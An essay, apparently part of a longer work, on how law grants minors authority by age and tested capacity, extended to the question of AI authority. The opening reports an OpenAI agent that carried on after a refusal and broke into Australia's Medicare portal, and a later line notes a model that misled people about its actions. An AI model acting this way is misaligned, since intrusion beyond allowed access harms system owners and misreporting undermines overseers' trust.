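In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

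OpenAI provided the explanation late. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after it was sent. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

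OpenAI also said that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). That statement covers the company's intent, but not why the agent carried on after a refusal. In October, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

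Nobody seems to have faced a legal sanction. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of news coverage from November, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. It also says the agent broke no current law, but that claim needs better support because ITPro notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. Such offences usually require a person who intended the access, however, and there may be no such person here, in which case a court would face Sparrow's problem.

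Services Australia's own staff did much of the repair. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, and had already begun to strengthen the portal. OpenAI provided technical information. It also apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about a separate intrusion within 48 hours.

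Until now, companies have been free to decide whether to report such breaches. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that his government plans compulsory reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes more cautious wording from the review, which recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and adds that the government did not publish the review's findings.

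The government will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if its directors knew nothing about it. The company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law for AI would let a court punish an AI company without identifying a person who intended the intrusion, but would spare a company that took proper care.

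Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. Australia would give up part of the penalty to get an explanation sooner. That would probably have been worthwhile in the Medicare case, because a warning in August would have let Services Australia start repairing its portal about a month earlier.

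## How age and maturity thresholds give people authority

Children gain authority over their own affairs, and become accountable for their actions, in stages. The law mostly bases these stages on age rather than on an assessment of each child. The ages differ widely, even within one country.

| Matter | Age in England |
|---|---|
| Answering to a criminal court | 10 |
| Consenting to sex | 16 |
| Consenting to medical treatment without first proving that one understands it | 16 |
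| Driving a car on the road | 17 |
| Binding oneself to most contracts | 18 |
| Voting for Parliament, or standing for it | 18 |

Scotland sets the age of criminal responsibility at 12 and lets people make most contracts at 16. Mata notes in *What is the current UK voting age?* that Scots can also vote at 16 for their own parliament and councils, though not yet for the parliament at Westminster. A 16-year-old who moves from Carlisle in England to Dumfries in Scotland gains these contract and voting powers without becoming more mature, so the ages can't simply be measurements of maturity.

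### What an age line is for

Age thresholds serve partly as a proxy for capacity. Parliament wants voters who can make a political choice, but it cannot interview millions of people to find out who can, so it treats an eighteenth birthday as good enough evidence.

Age thresholds also protect young people. If a 17-year-old buys a £3,000 necklace on credit, she can usually hold the jeweller to the deal, but he can't make her pay, even if she understood the contract perfectly. A court may order her to give the necklace back. The rule makes an exception for necessaries, such as food and suitable clothes, because children would be worse off if nobody would sell them food on credit. In 1908, when adulthood began at 21, a Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge student who was still a minor for clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had plenty to wear,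 which would have been irrelevant if the rule were only about capacity.

A minimum age can also protect other people with little effort. Shops in England may not sell kitchen knives to anyone under 18. A shop assistant can check a date of birth in a few seconds, but she can't judge a stranger's character in that time. If she were legally required to try, she would probably trust the customers who looked like her own family.

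Many age lines do more than one of these jobs. A young person who could prove that she was as capable as an adult would have a real complaint against a line that only stands in for capacity, but the proof may not matter if the line protects her. Franklin-Hall, whose argument Nelkin discusses in *What Should the Voting Age Be?*, defends compulsory education for teenagers on protective grounds. He accepts that they may already have the abilities that autonomy requires, but thinks that limiting their choices at this stage leaves them better able to direct the rest of their lives.

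### Testing the person instead

For medical treatment, English law also allows a child's maturity to be assessed individually. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes.

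Doctors now call such a child "Gillick competent", but the phrase can mislead, because the test applies to a particular decision and not to the child as a whole. A 13-year-old may well understand what it means to have a plaster cast on her wrist, but she may not understand a heart operation that would affect whether she could later have children.

From the age of 16, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies in England and Wales, and it reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who thinks otherwise must show that, because of some impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, she cannot do at least one of four things:

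- understand the information relevant to the decision,
- retain it for long enough to decide,
- use or weigh it,
- communicate a decision by any means.

Before concluding that a person lacks the capacity to make a decision, others must take all practicable steps to help her make it. They may not reach that conclusion merely because of her age or appearance, or because the decision is unwise.

Suppose a man with dementia wants to leave hospital and go home, where he has fallen twice. He may still be able to make this decision even if by evening he has forgotten what the doctor told him that morning, because he only has to remember the facts while he weighs the danger of another fall against living among his own things. If he insists that he has never fallen, even when the nurse points to the cast on his arm, he may be unable to use the information.

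Under this approach, even a patient with delusions can keep the right to refuse treatment, as a case from 1993, before the Act, shows. C, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, had the delusion that he'd had a great medical career. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon put his chance of survival at 15 per cent without an amputation. C refused the operation, and he survived with his leg. The court upheld his refusal because he had understood the surgeon's information, believed it in his own way and weighed it.

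Age still matters in this system because it determines who has the burden of proof. A 15-year-old patient has to show that she understands, while a 16-year-old is presumed to understand unless someone shows otherwise. The system is practical because serious medical decisions are fairly rare and a trained person is already in the room. It also depends on that person acting in good faith, which patients can usually count on more safely than voters could when the official belonged to a rival party.

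### Whether risky choices need more capacity

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that no single level of ability makes a patient competent. In their view, a standard of competence has to balance respect for the patient's choice against the harm that choice may cause her, so the required ability should rise with the risk. A patient with pneumonia might need only a rough understanding to accept an antibiotic that will almost certainly cure her, but a much better one to refuse it if she would probably die without it.

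Buchanan and Brock accepted the consequence that a patient may be fit to consent to a treatment but unfit to refuse it. Critics, including the philosopher Mark Wicclair, find this very odd. The patient has the same two options and the same facts whether she says yes or no, so if she can weigh them well enough to say yes, it is hard to see what further ability she needs to say no. Another worry is that, in practice, a patient whose agreement counts but whose refusal doesn't has no authority over the decision, because the doctor gets his way whatever she says.

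In 1992 the English Court of Appeal ordered that a 16-year-old girl with anorexia be moved to a specialist unit, although she refused to go. It held that her statutory right to consent to treatment did not make her refusal binding. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. Either the girl or her parents could provide one, and the doctor needed only one. This explains why her consent was enough to permit treatment but her refusal was not enough to prevent it, without assuming that refusing takes more ability than consenting. The court kept the power to protect her from a decision that might kill her.

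Uncertainty provides a better defence of Buchanan and Brock's conclusion. A doctor rarely knows for sure whether a patient has capacity. Let *q* be the chance that she lacks it, *H* the harm of letting an incapable patient refuse, and *W* the wrong of forcing treatment on a capable one. Overriding her does less expected harm than respecting her refusal when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *H*).

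If the harm and the wrong are equally serious, the doctor should override the patient only if she more likely than not lacks capacity. If the harm is nine times as serious, a 10 per cent chance that she lacks capacity is enough. On this reasoning, a patient who is 80 per cent likely to have capacity may accept the antibiotic, since little harm follows if the doctor is mistaken about her, but she may not refuse it. The level of ability that counts as capacity is the same in both cases, but the doctor must be more certain that she has it when she refuses.

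This removes the paradox, but capable people who are frightened, inarticulate or speaking a second language will have their capacity doubted more often, and will more often lose control of the decisions that matter most to them. The Mental Capacity Act does not adopt the rule and applies the balance of probabilities to every question of capacity, however grave the decision. Risk still matters indirectly, because a patient must understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice. A decision with more serious consequences can therefore be harder to make, even though the standard is the same.

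### Thinking clearly and holding back

Psychologists have found that young people reach adult levels of different abilities at different ages. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which supports logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, and psychosocial maturity did so only after 18. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a similar gap in an earlier study of more than 900 people, whose self-control and concern for the future kept developing into their twenties.

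The studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up. They also report averages, so many 15-year-olds will have more self-control than many 25-year-olds. A score on a memory task is only indirect evidence of how well someone would choose a mortgage or a member of parliament. But the pattern appeared across eleven countries, which makes it less likely to be a product of American schools or parenting.

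If the pattern is right, there is no single age at which people become mature. In a passage that Nelkin quotes, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009) suggest that by 16, adolescents probably decide as maturely as adults when they have time to reflect, little emotional or social pressure, and someone to give them objective information. A teenager discussing an operation with a doctor may have all of these, but one deciding whether to overtake a lorry while friends urge them on has none.

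### Driving by degrees

Graduated driving licences give new drivers authority in stages. New Zealand introduced a national scheme in 1987, and American states later adopted their own. A beginner typically drives only with a supervisor. After some months she may drive alone, but not late at night or with a car full of other teenagers. If she keeps out of trouble, these restrictions end after a further period. No official has to judge her maturity. The rules let her practise in easier conditions while keeping her away from those in which poor self-control does the most damage.

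McCartt and colleagues (2010) compared American states by the strength of their licensing laws. In states with laws they rated good, the rate of fatal crashes among drivers aged 15 to 17 was 30 per cent lower than in states with laws they rated poor. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) examined national records from 1986 to 2007 and found that strong schemes were associated with a 26 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12 per cent higher rate among 18-year-olds. Perhaps some teenagers waited until 18, when most restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with full rights and no experience. States also differ in ways that such comparisons may miss. Still, the result suggests that a scheme should tie restrictions to experience as well as age, so that an 18-year-old beginner goes through the same steps as a younger one.

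### Voting at 16

Voting has no equivalent of a learner's permit, because a first vote counts as much as a fiftieth. Showing that elections affect young people is not enough to justify giving them the vote. The all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, would also cover a two-year-old, whose parents can take her interests into account when they vote.

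The philosopher Nelkin presumes that every citizen may vote unless there is a good reason to exclude her. Voting lets people protect their interests and marks them as equals who can govern themselves. The usual reason for excluding teenagers is that they lack some capacity. Many supporters of a lower voting age reply that 16-year-olds reason as well as adults. Nelkin thinks a voter must also be able to act on her judgement, which adolescents are less able to do than adults.

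Nelkin answers that the lag matters little for voting. Pressure from friends is strongest between 14 and 18, but its strength varies with the kind of decision. A vote is private, so a teenager who defies her friends faces no obvious penalty, and she has the weeks of a campaign to think. Nelkin therefore defends 16 as a proxy for the capacities that voting requires, and would change the age if better evidence supported a different one.

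Nicholas Munn, whom Nelkin discusses, pointed out that Australian courts can convict a 14-year-old, and even a 10-year-old if the prosecution proves that the child knew the act was wrong. Understanding an election seems no harder than that, so he argued that Australia could not consistently deny 14-year-olds the vote for lack of capacity. But crimes are often impulsive, and teenagers often commit them in groups, where self-control matters most. On Nelkin's account, people may therefore be ready to vote before they are ready to bear full criminal responsibility. In England, people become criminally responsible eight years before they can vote.

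Opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 can cite Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton, who found that British 16- and 17-year-olds were well behind adults in political knowledge, interest in politics and the stability of their preferences. Tommy Peto replied that people who cannot vote have less reason to follow politics, and may catch up once they can. Researchers can check this in Austria, which lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007. Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012) used survey data from the 2009 European election to compare young Austrians with older ones. Those under 18 were less inclined to vote, but lower ability or motivation did not explain the difference. They also chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did.

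Official records show that about 64 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds voted in Vienna's 2010 election, compared with about 56 per cent of those aged 18 to 20 (Zeglovits and Aichholzer, 2014). The town of Krems had a similar gap two years later. *UK to lower voting age to 16 in landmark electoral reform* (Tabahriti and M, 2025) reports a House of Commons Library finding, based on research from several countries, that people who got the vote at 16 were more likely to use it than people who first got it at 18, and that the change had not affected who won. Turnout is poor evidence of capacity, though, because most 16-year-olds live with their parents and may go to the polling station with them, while many 19-year-olds have just moved to a new town.

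A different objection concerns parents' influence. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues that parents have a right to shape their children's values, and that if those children could vote, parents would in effect have more than one vote each. Nelkin answers that parents would influence their children's votes but not control them. A girl who adopts her mother's politics because she finds the reasons good is exercising her own judgement, and although parents can enforce rules at home, they can't see how their children vote in a polling booth. This seems right for most families, though it would be less convincing if many teenagers voted by post at home, where their parents could watch.

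### Adults who would fail

Critics of the voting age often accuse its defenders of a double standard. The law bars a well-informed 17-year-old from voting because people her age are presumed to lack competence, yet it allows a 50-year-old who cannot name a single party to vote. Since 2006, British law has prohibited denying adults the vote because of their mental state.

The change now before Parliament would give the vote to about 1.7 million 16- and 17-year-olds, and about 48 million people were registered for the 2024 election. Suppose that 80 per cent of the teenagers and 95 per cent of the registered voters have the necessary capacities. Keeping the voting age at 18 would then exclude 340,000 people who lack those capacities, while 2.4 million others who lack them could still vote. It would therefore exclude only about one in eight of the people who lack the capacities, along with 1.36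 million teenagers who have them. The percentages are invented, but registered voters outnumber the teenagers so heavily that any plausible figures would give a similar result.

Defenders can reply that making someone wait is different from taking her vote away. The 17-year-old will be able to vote within a year, along with everyone else her age, whereas an adult who failed a test might never vote again and would know that the state had judged her unfit. Nelkin partly accepts this reasoning. She thinks using age as a proxy for capacity is somewhat unjust to capable people below the threshold, but that temporary exclusion may be the least bad option, and she suggests that young people might be allowed to prove their capacity early.

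So the double standard is defensible in principle, because there are good reasons not to test adults that are unrelated to their competence. But we can't use those reasons to decide where to set the age line. If the incompetence of some adults were enough reason to abolish the line, five-year-olds would have to be allowed to vote too. An age line makes sense only if most people below it lack the relevant capacity. That is probably true of a line at 10 and, based on the evidence from Austria, probably false of a line at 16.

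### What literacy tests did

The obvious alternative to a proxy such as age is to test people directly, and the history of voting in the American South explains why few people want to. From the late nineteenth century, southern states required people to show that they could read before they could vote, and often to explain a passage of the state constitution to the satisfaction of a local registrar. Because the registrar chose the passage and judged the answer, he could give a white farmer one sentence and a Black teacher a page of tax law. Some states also exempted men whose ancestors had been able to vote before the Civil War, which in practice meant white men.

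In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of Black adults were registered to vote shortly before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 per cent were registered two years later. The Act suspended literacy tests in much of the South and also sent federal officials to register voters, so the tests were not the only barrier it removed. But hundreds of thousands of people had not learned to read in two years, so the speed of the change shows how little the tests had to do with reading.

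An age threshold gives officials far less room to cheat than a test of maturity does, because a registrar who dislikes an applicant cannot change her date of birth. This may be a stronger argument for using age in voting than its accuracy as a measure of maturity, since the people in power have an interest in who votes.

### Registration as a test

Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, thinks a test can avoid this history. He agrees that voters should be competent, since the state enforces the result on everyone. But he argues that "political maturity", the property age is supposed to stand in for, is too controversial a basis for deciding who may vote, because any detailed account of it would rank citizens by knowledge and moral insight. Estlund's objection to rule by experts also applies to such a ranking.

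Cook also finds the idea of maturity hopelessly vague. Someone who is mature at 18 was surely mature the day before, and repeating that reasoning day by day would make even a one-year-old mature. Clayton had answered this with a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man receives $10,000 each time he accepts an imperceptible increase in pain. Each step looks worthwhile, but he ends up rich and in agony, so he ought to choose a stopping point in advance. Clayton thought a country should likewise fix a voting age and keep to it. Cook objects that maturity, unlike money and pain, doesn't come in measurable amounts. But a country can draw a reasonable line without such precise measurement. A limit of 20 miles per hour near a school is sensible even though there is no exact speed at which driving past it becomes dangerous.

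Cook proposes abolishing the voting age and using registration itself as the test. Anyone who wanted to vote would go in person to a registration office, give her name, address and date of birth, read a short statement of the rules, sign it, and later vote alone in a booth. He compares this to a company that needs someone fluent in a particular language and advertises the job only in that language. People who can't read the advertisement never learn that they have failed. Similarly, a toddler wouldn't know what she was missing, so the test would spare her the humiliation of being turned down.

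The comparison works for toddlers but not for adults. A man of 60 who never learned to read knows that there is an election, and would know why he was barred from voting. British polling staff must mark the ballot for a voter who says he cannot read. At India's first general election, in 1951 and 1952, most voters were illiterate, so each candidate had a separate ballot box marked with a symbol. Cook says people who cannot read struggle to get basic information about the choices. That claim was more plausible before radio, and it does not justify taking the vote from someone who listens to the news every evening.

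Cook is also too confident about the history. Officials caused much of the injustice of the southern literacy tests by applying them unequally, but Cook attributes it to unequal schooling and would permit a test only where everyone has had a fair chance to learn. On Louisiana's registration form, applicants had to state their age in years, months and days, and registrars rejected Black applicants who miscounted by a day. Cook's form is simpler, since applicants provide a name, an address and a date of birth, but somebody still has to decide whether a misspelt street name counts as a failure.

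To show that young children would do no harm at the polls, Cook relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. In its simplest form, it holds that if voters choose between a right and a wrong answer independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Cook takes it that adding less competent voters improves the result as long as the average stays better than chance. That isn't true in general. One voter who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than with two companions who are right 60 per cent of the time, because the majority of the three is right only about 79 per cent of the time:

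0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.79.

In a large electorate the damage would usually be tiny, so his conclusion might still hold. The more serious problem is that children's votes may not be independent. If thousands of seven-year-olds vote as their parents tell them, or for the candidate in a popular cartoon, their errors will not cancel out. Private voting stops anyone from watching a child vote, but she can still be influenced by what she heard beforehand.

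Cook's best argument is that adults owe children real chances to practise the skills of citizenship, and that a school council is a poor substitute for an election about hospitals and taxes. If a child's first vote goes to the losing side, she has a reason to ask why so many people disagreed with her. This supports letting people start voting while they are still at school and have teachers to help them, but a voting age of 16 would achieve most of that.

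### The bill before Parliament

Britain may soon adopt Nelkin's threshold of 16. The Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced on 12 February 2026, would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections. *Votes at 16* (2026), from the ministry for local government and elections (MHCLG), explains that the bill would also let people register from 14. The Commons passed the bill and sent it to the Lords after a last debate on amendments on 2 September, recorded in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

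Ministers rest their case mainly on young people's stake in the future and on the habit of voting. The ministry says that decisions made now will affect the young for their entire lives. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, argued that 16-year-olds can pay taxes and should have a say in how the government spends the money. Both arguments also apply to an eight-year-old, who will live with today's decisions for even longer and pays VAT on sweets. To explain why the voting age should be 16 and not 8, the government needs the argument from capacity, which it hardly mentions.

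The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for votes at 16, hopes that people who start voting earlier will keep the habit. Its *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) cites a survey in which 65.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said they had voted in 2024, compared with 88.6 per cent of those aged 66 and over. The Austrian turnout figures give the society's hope some support, but they cover people's first elections, not the decades that follow.

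In the Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Udny-Lister accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise" and called the bill flawed because 16-year-olds would be able to vote but not to stand for election. Llewelyn reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* that the minister, Baroness Taylor, replied that 16 and 17 are important ages for personal development and education. Her answer makes sense if the two age limits serve different purposes, since a seat in Parliament would end a teenager's schooling and voting takes only an hour. On the charge of partisan advantage, Lady Taylor noted that the same critics had warned her that the new voters would choose Reform and the Greens.

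UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), the list of committee-stage amendments, includes proposals to keep the voting age at 18, to hold a referendum, and to substitute 17 to make ministers explain why they chose 16. The Conservative front bench has said it will not oppose votes at 16, because the policy was in Labour's manifesto, so that age will probably survive. The bill had not become law by late November, when peers at committee stage had yet to consider Lord Pack's proposal for an independent review. UK Parliament's *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill* would require the review to examine, among other things, whether the new voters understand how to vote and how officials count their votes. The review would report within a year of the first general election under the new rules. The Scottish Parliament's research service expects the bill to become law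 in time for the next general election, which must take place by 15 August 2029 (SPICe Spotlight, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

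## What the comparison with minors shows about AI systems

The way children gain authority suggests a similar path for AI systems. The argument from analogy is simple:

1. People gain authority over a matter when they have certain capacities.
2. Some AI systems have those capacities, or soon will.
3. Those systems should therefore gain the same authority.

The conclusion follows only if having the capacities is enough, and even for people it often isn't. A 17-year-old who understands a contract perfectly can usually cancel it, and one who follows politics closely can't vote in elections to the Westminster parliament. Some lawyers also doubt that having the capacities is enough for AI. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* quotes Batenka's view that it is a mistake to give AI systems more legal rights and duties as they become more autonomous or aware, partly because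 this could shield the developers, users and companies behind them.

### A system that passes the consent test

Suppose a doctor questions a language model as they would a 14-year-old who may need an operation on a broken wrist. The doctor asks what the operation involves, what could go wrong, what will happen without it, and why one option seems better. The model answers more clearly than most adults would. It seems to understand fully what the doctor proposes, by the standard that English courts apply to children under 16.

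That standard gives a child authority only over her own treatment. She may consent to an operation on her own wrist but not on a classmate's, however well she understands it. The model has no body to treat, so the same authority would be useless to it. The nearest equivalent would be a right to accept or refuse changes to its own software, but a system with no interests would have nothing to protect by refusing. If the hospital wants the model to decide for unconscious patients, it is offering the model a position of authority over other people, and passing a child's test of consent doesn't qualify anyone for that.

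The model's answers may also fail to show what a child's answers would show. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists learn what an answer reveals by studying a particular population. In a simple model of a test, the score on question *i* is

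*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*,

where *ξ* is the trait that the test should measure, *λᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on it, *αᵢ* is a constant and *εᵢ* is random noise. "What could happen if you don't have the operation?" may have a high *λ* for children, who have to think about it. For a model trained on thousands of hospital leaflets, *λ* could be close to zero, and a perfect answer would then reveal very little about its ability to weigh a risk.

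A normal score on a personality questionnaire can be misleading, because a model can get one by giving the same answer to every question. Suppose a model answers 4 throughout, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the questions are reverse-scored, so a 4 on those counts as 2, and the model's average is 3. That is within the range of people's averages, 2.89 to 3.66, in a reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite.

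The objection is weaker against a conversation, because a doctor can ask follow-up questions and repeat a question in different words. Rewording helps because *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that small changes in phrasing can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict. The model may weigh risks very well. To find out, the hospital needs tests designed and checked for AI systems, which Sühr and colleagues recommend.

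### Why AI systems have no equivalent of age

Age works as a proxy for competence because most children develop on roughly the same schedule. Someone who knows only that 10,000 people are 18 can predict that most of them could follow an election. For an AI system, the obvious substitutes for age are its release date, its version number and its size.

Release date is the best of these. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) combined scores on five standard tests for 19 language models and found that newer models generally did better. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 58 on a scale from 0 for the weakest model in the sample to 100 for the strongest, while Llama 2, which Meta released four months later, scored 0. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not whether a model stays within its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra had a higher version number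 than GPT-6 Astra but was more likely to mislead people about what it had done.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its ability. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that larger models may do worse than smaller ones on some tests. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that a genome model with 200 million parameters outperformed one nearly 200 times larger.

A law that granted authority to every model above a certain version number would also be easy to cheat. Nobody can change a voter's date of birth, but developers choose their own version numbers, so a company that wants to sell its next model as mature can call it 7.0.

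### Good at hard tasks, bad at easy ones

A doctor who hears a 14-year-old girl explain an operation can assume that she also knows which wrist hurts, recognises her mother, and remembers what the doctor said a minute ago. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, wrote that many human abilities are highly correlated and improve together "from birth to adulthood". This oversimplifies, since self-restraint matures later than reasoning, but it fairly describes the basic abilities that adults expect of each other.

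AI models can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1 per cent of the time. People scored 90.1 per cent, according to R&D World. R&D World also describes a test that asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 wrongly recommended walking.

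Newer models have probably stopped making many of these mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were harder to describe than simple errors. He asked it to recreate a difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced an accurate website that he found "a brutal slog", and then a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick wasn't always sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

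A model can be much better at some tasks than others even when abilities are strongly correlated across models. Among Krakauer's 19 models, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with a typical 40 to 60 per cent in tests of people, so by this measure models' abilities go together more closely than ours. But suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 30 and 50 on a clock test. The correlation is perfect, yet the latest model still misreads half the clocks. Krakauer also warns that correlations are inflated because early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything. On a set of four tests, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released since September 2024, although only four models were in the later group.

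Because of this unevenness, a hospital cannot infer one of an AI system's abilities from another, the way the doctor does with the girl's. Employers have the same problem. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, note that recruiters look for specialist skills because they can assume that all adult applicants share basic abilities such as perception and reasoning. Employers cannot safely assume this of AI systems. The researchers also argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a known pattern is easier to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, since people can plan around failures they expect.

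### Future members of the community

A 15-year-old already belongs to the community and will receive an adult's authority in three years. Her exclusion is tolerable in large part because it is temporary, but an AI system has no set date on which it will receive that authority.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* considers an argument that would reduce this difference. Some people think embryos should be legal persons because they have the potential to become people. By the same logic, an AI that may come to share human characteristics would be one too. Idaho and Utah accept the conclusion only for embryos, and have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. Even a strong argument from potential would not support granting AI systems authority now, just as a law student's potential to become a judge does not allow her to sentence anyone.

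A child's future membership does justify a presumption in her favour, like the one Nelkin makes for voting. With the refund system, the burden of justification falls instead on whoever wants to give it authority. This need not be prejudice against machines, because the same burden falls on anyone who wants to appoint a judge. It would be prejudice if the system were a person, like the imaginary Emma, and wanted authority only over its own life.

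Age limits also protect young people from their own decisions, which is why even a capable teenager may have to wait. An AI system without interests needs no such protection, so this is not a reason to refuse it authority. Applying the protective rules to AI would also do harm. If AI purchasing agents could get out of contracts as minors can, a company could let its agent place 100 orders, keep those that turned out well and cancel the rest.

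### One test for every copy

If an examiner wrongly passes a teenager on a driving test, the mistake puts one unsafe driver on the road. Passing an AI model would license all its copies, which would share any fault the examiner missed, so the examiner also has to consider how many copies will run.

People also keep their authority once they come of age, because an 18-year-old will be much the same next week. A developer, however, can replace an AI system overnight without changing its name. Suppose a hospital has 10 difficult bed allocations a week and its supplier updates the model every three months. The hospital will see about 130 such cases between updates, and even a perfect record on them would show only that the error rate is below about 2.3 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 300 cases, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model twice. According to Kinniment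 and colleagues, capabilities are also getting harder to measure as they improve. The hospital could require the supplier to keep the approved version running until the new one has passed its own trial.

### Whether testing only AI is a double standard

A defender of the analogy can reply that most of these objections rely on a double standard. A 50-year-old may vote, refuse surgery or sign a mortgage without proving that she can decide well, and some adults make these decisions badly. If capacity is the criterion, it seems unfair to require an AI system to prove it when adults don't have to.

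The reply leaves out what people already know about adults. Suppose 95 per cent of adults can make a certain decision competently, while a new AI system has a 30 per cent chance of being competent. A competent candidate passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one passes 20 per cent of the time. If the system passes once, the chance that it is competent rises to 67 per cent. Two passes raise it to 91 per cent, and three to 98 per cent, which is higher than the 95 per cent for an untested adult. The standard is the same for both, but the system needs more evidence to meet it because it starts from a lower probability.

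By this calculation, asking for a fourth and fifth test after a system has met the standard would be a double standard, unless the decision were riskier or the tests unreliable. The passes also have to be independent, because three passes provide little more evidence than one if the system recognises every test in the same way.

The reply's comparison with voters and patients, who don't have to qualify, is also wrong because a bed system decides on others' behalf. People who do that often have to qualify. Surgeons sit examinations, and airline pilots are retested in a simulator about every six months, so it is normal to test a bed system before it decides about patients. The main reasons for not testing voters are that it would humiliate those who failed and let officials rig the electorate, and neither applies to a bed system.

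The complaint is justified when people compare an AI system with an idealised human instead of with the managers it would replace. A hospital that tests the system should be willing to test the managers too.

### Treating digital minds as legal minors

If the law came to recognise some AI systems as persons, it could class them as minors and make their developers their guardians. Minors have a strong claim to protection but limited authority, which could suit a being whose interests matter before anyone can trust its judgement. *The Participation Game* (2023) describes children as having special rights but few accountabilities, and their parents as having considerable accountabilities.

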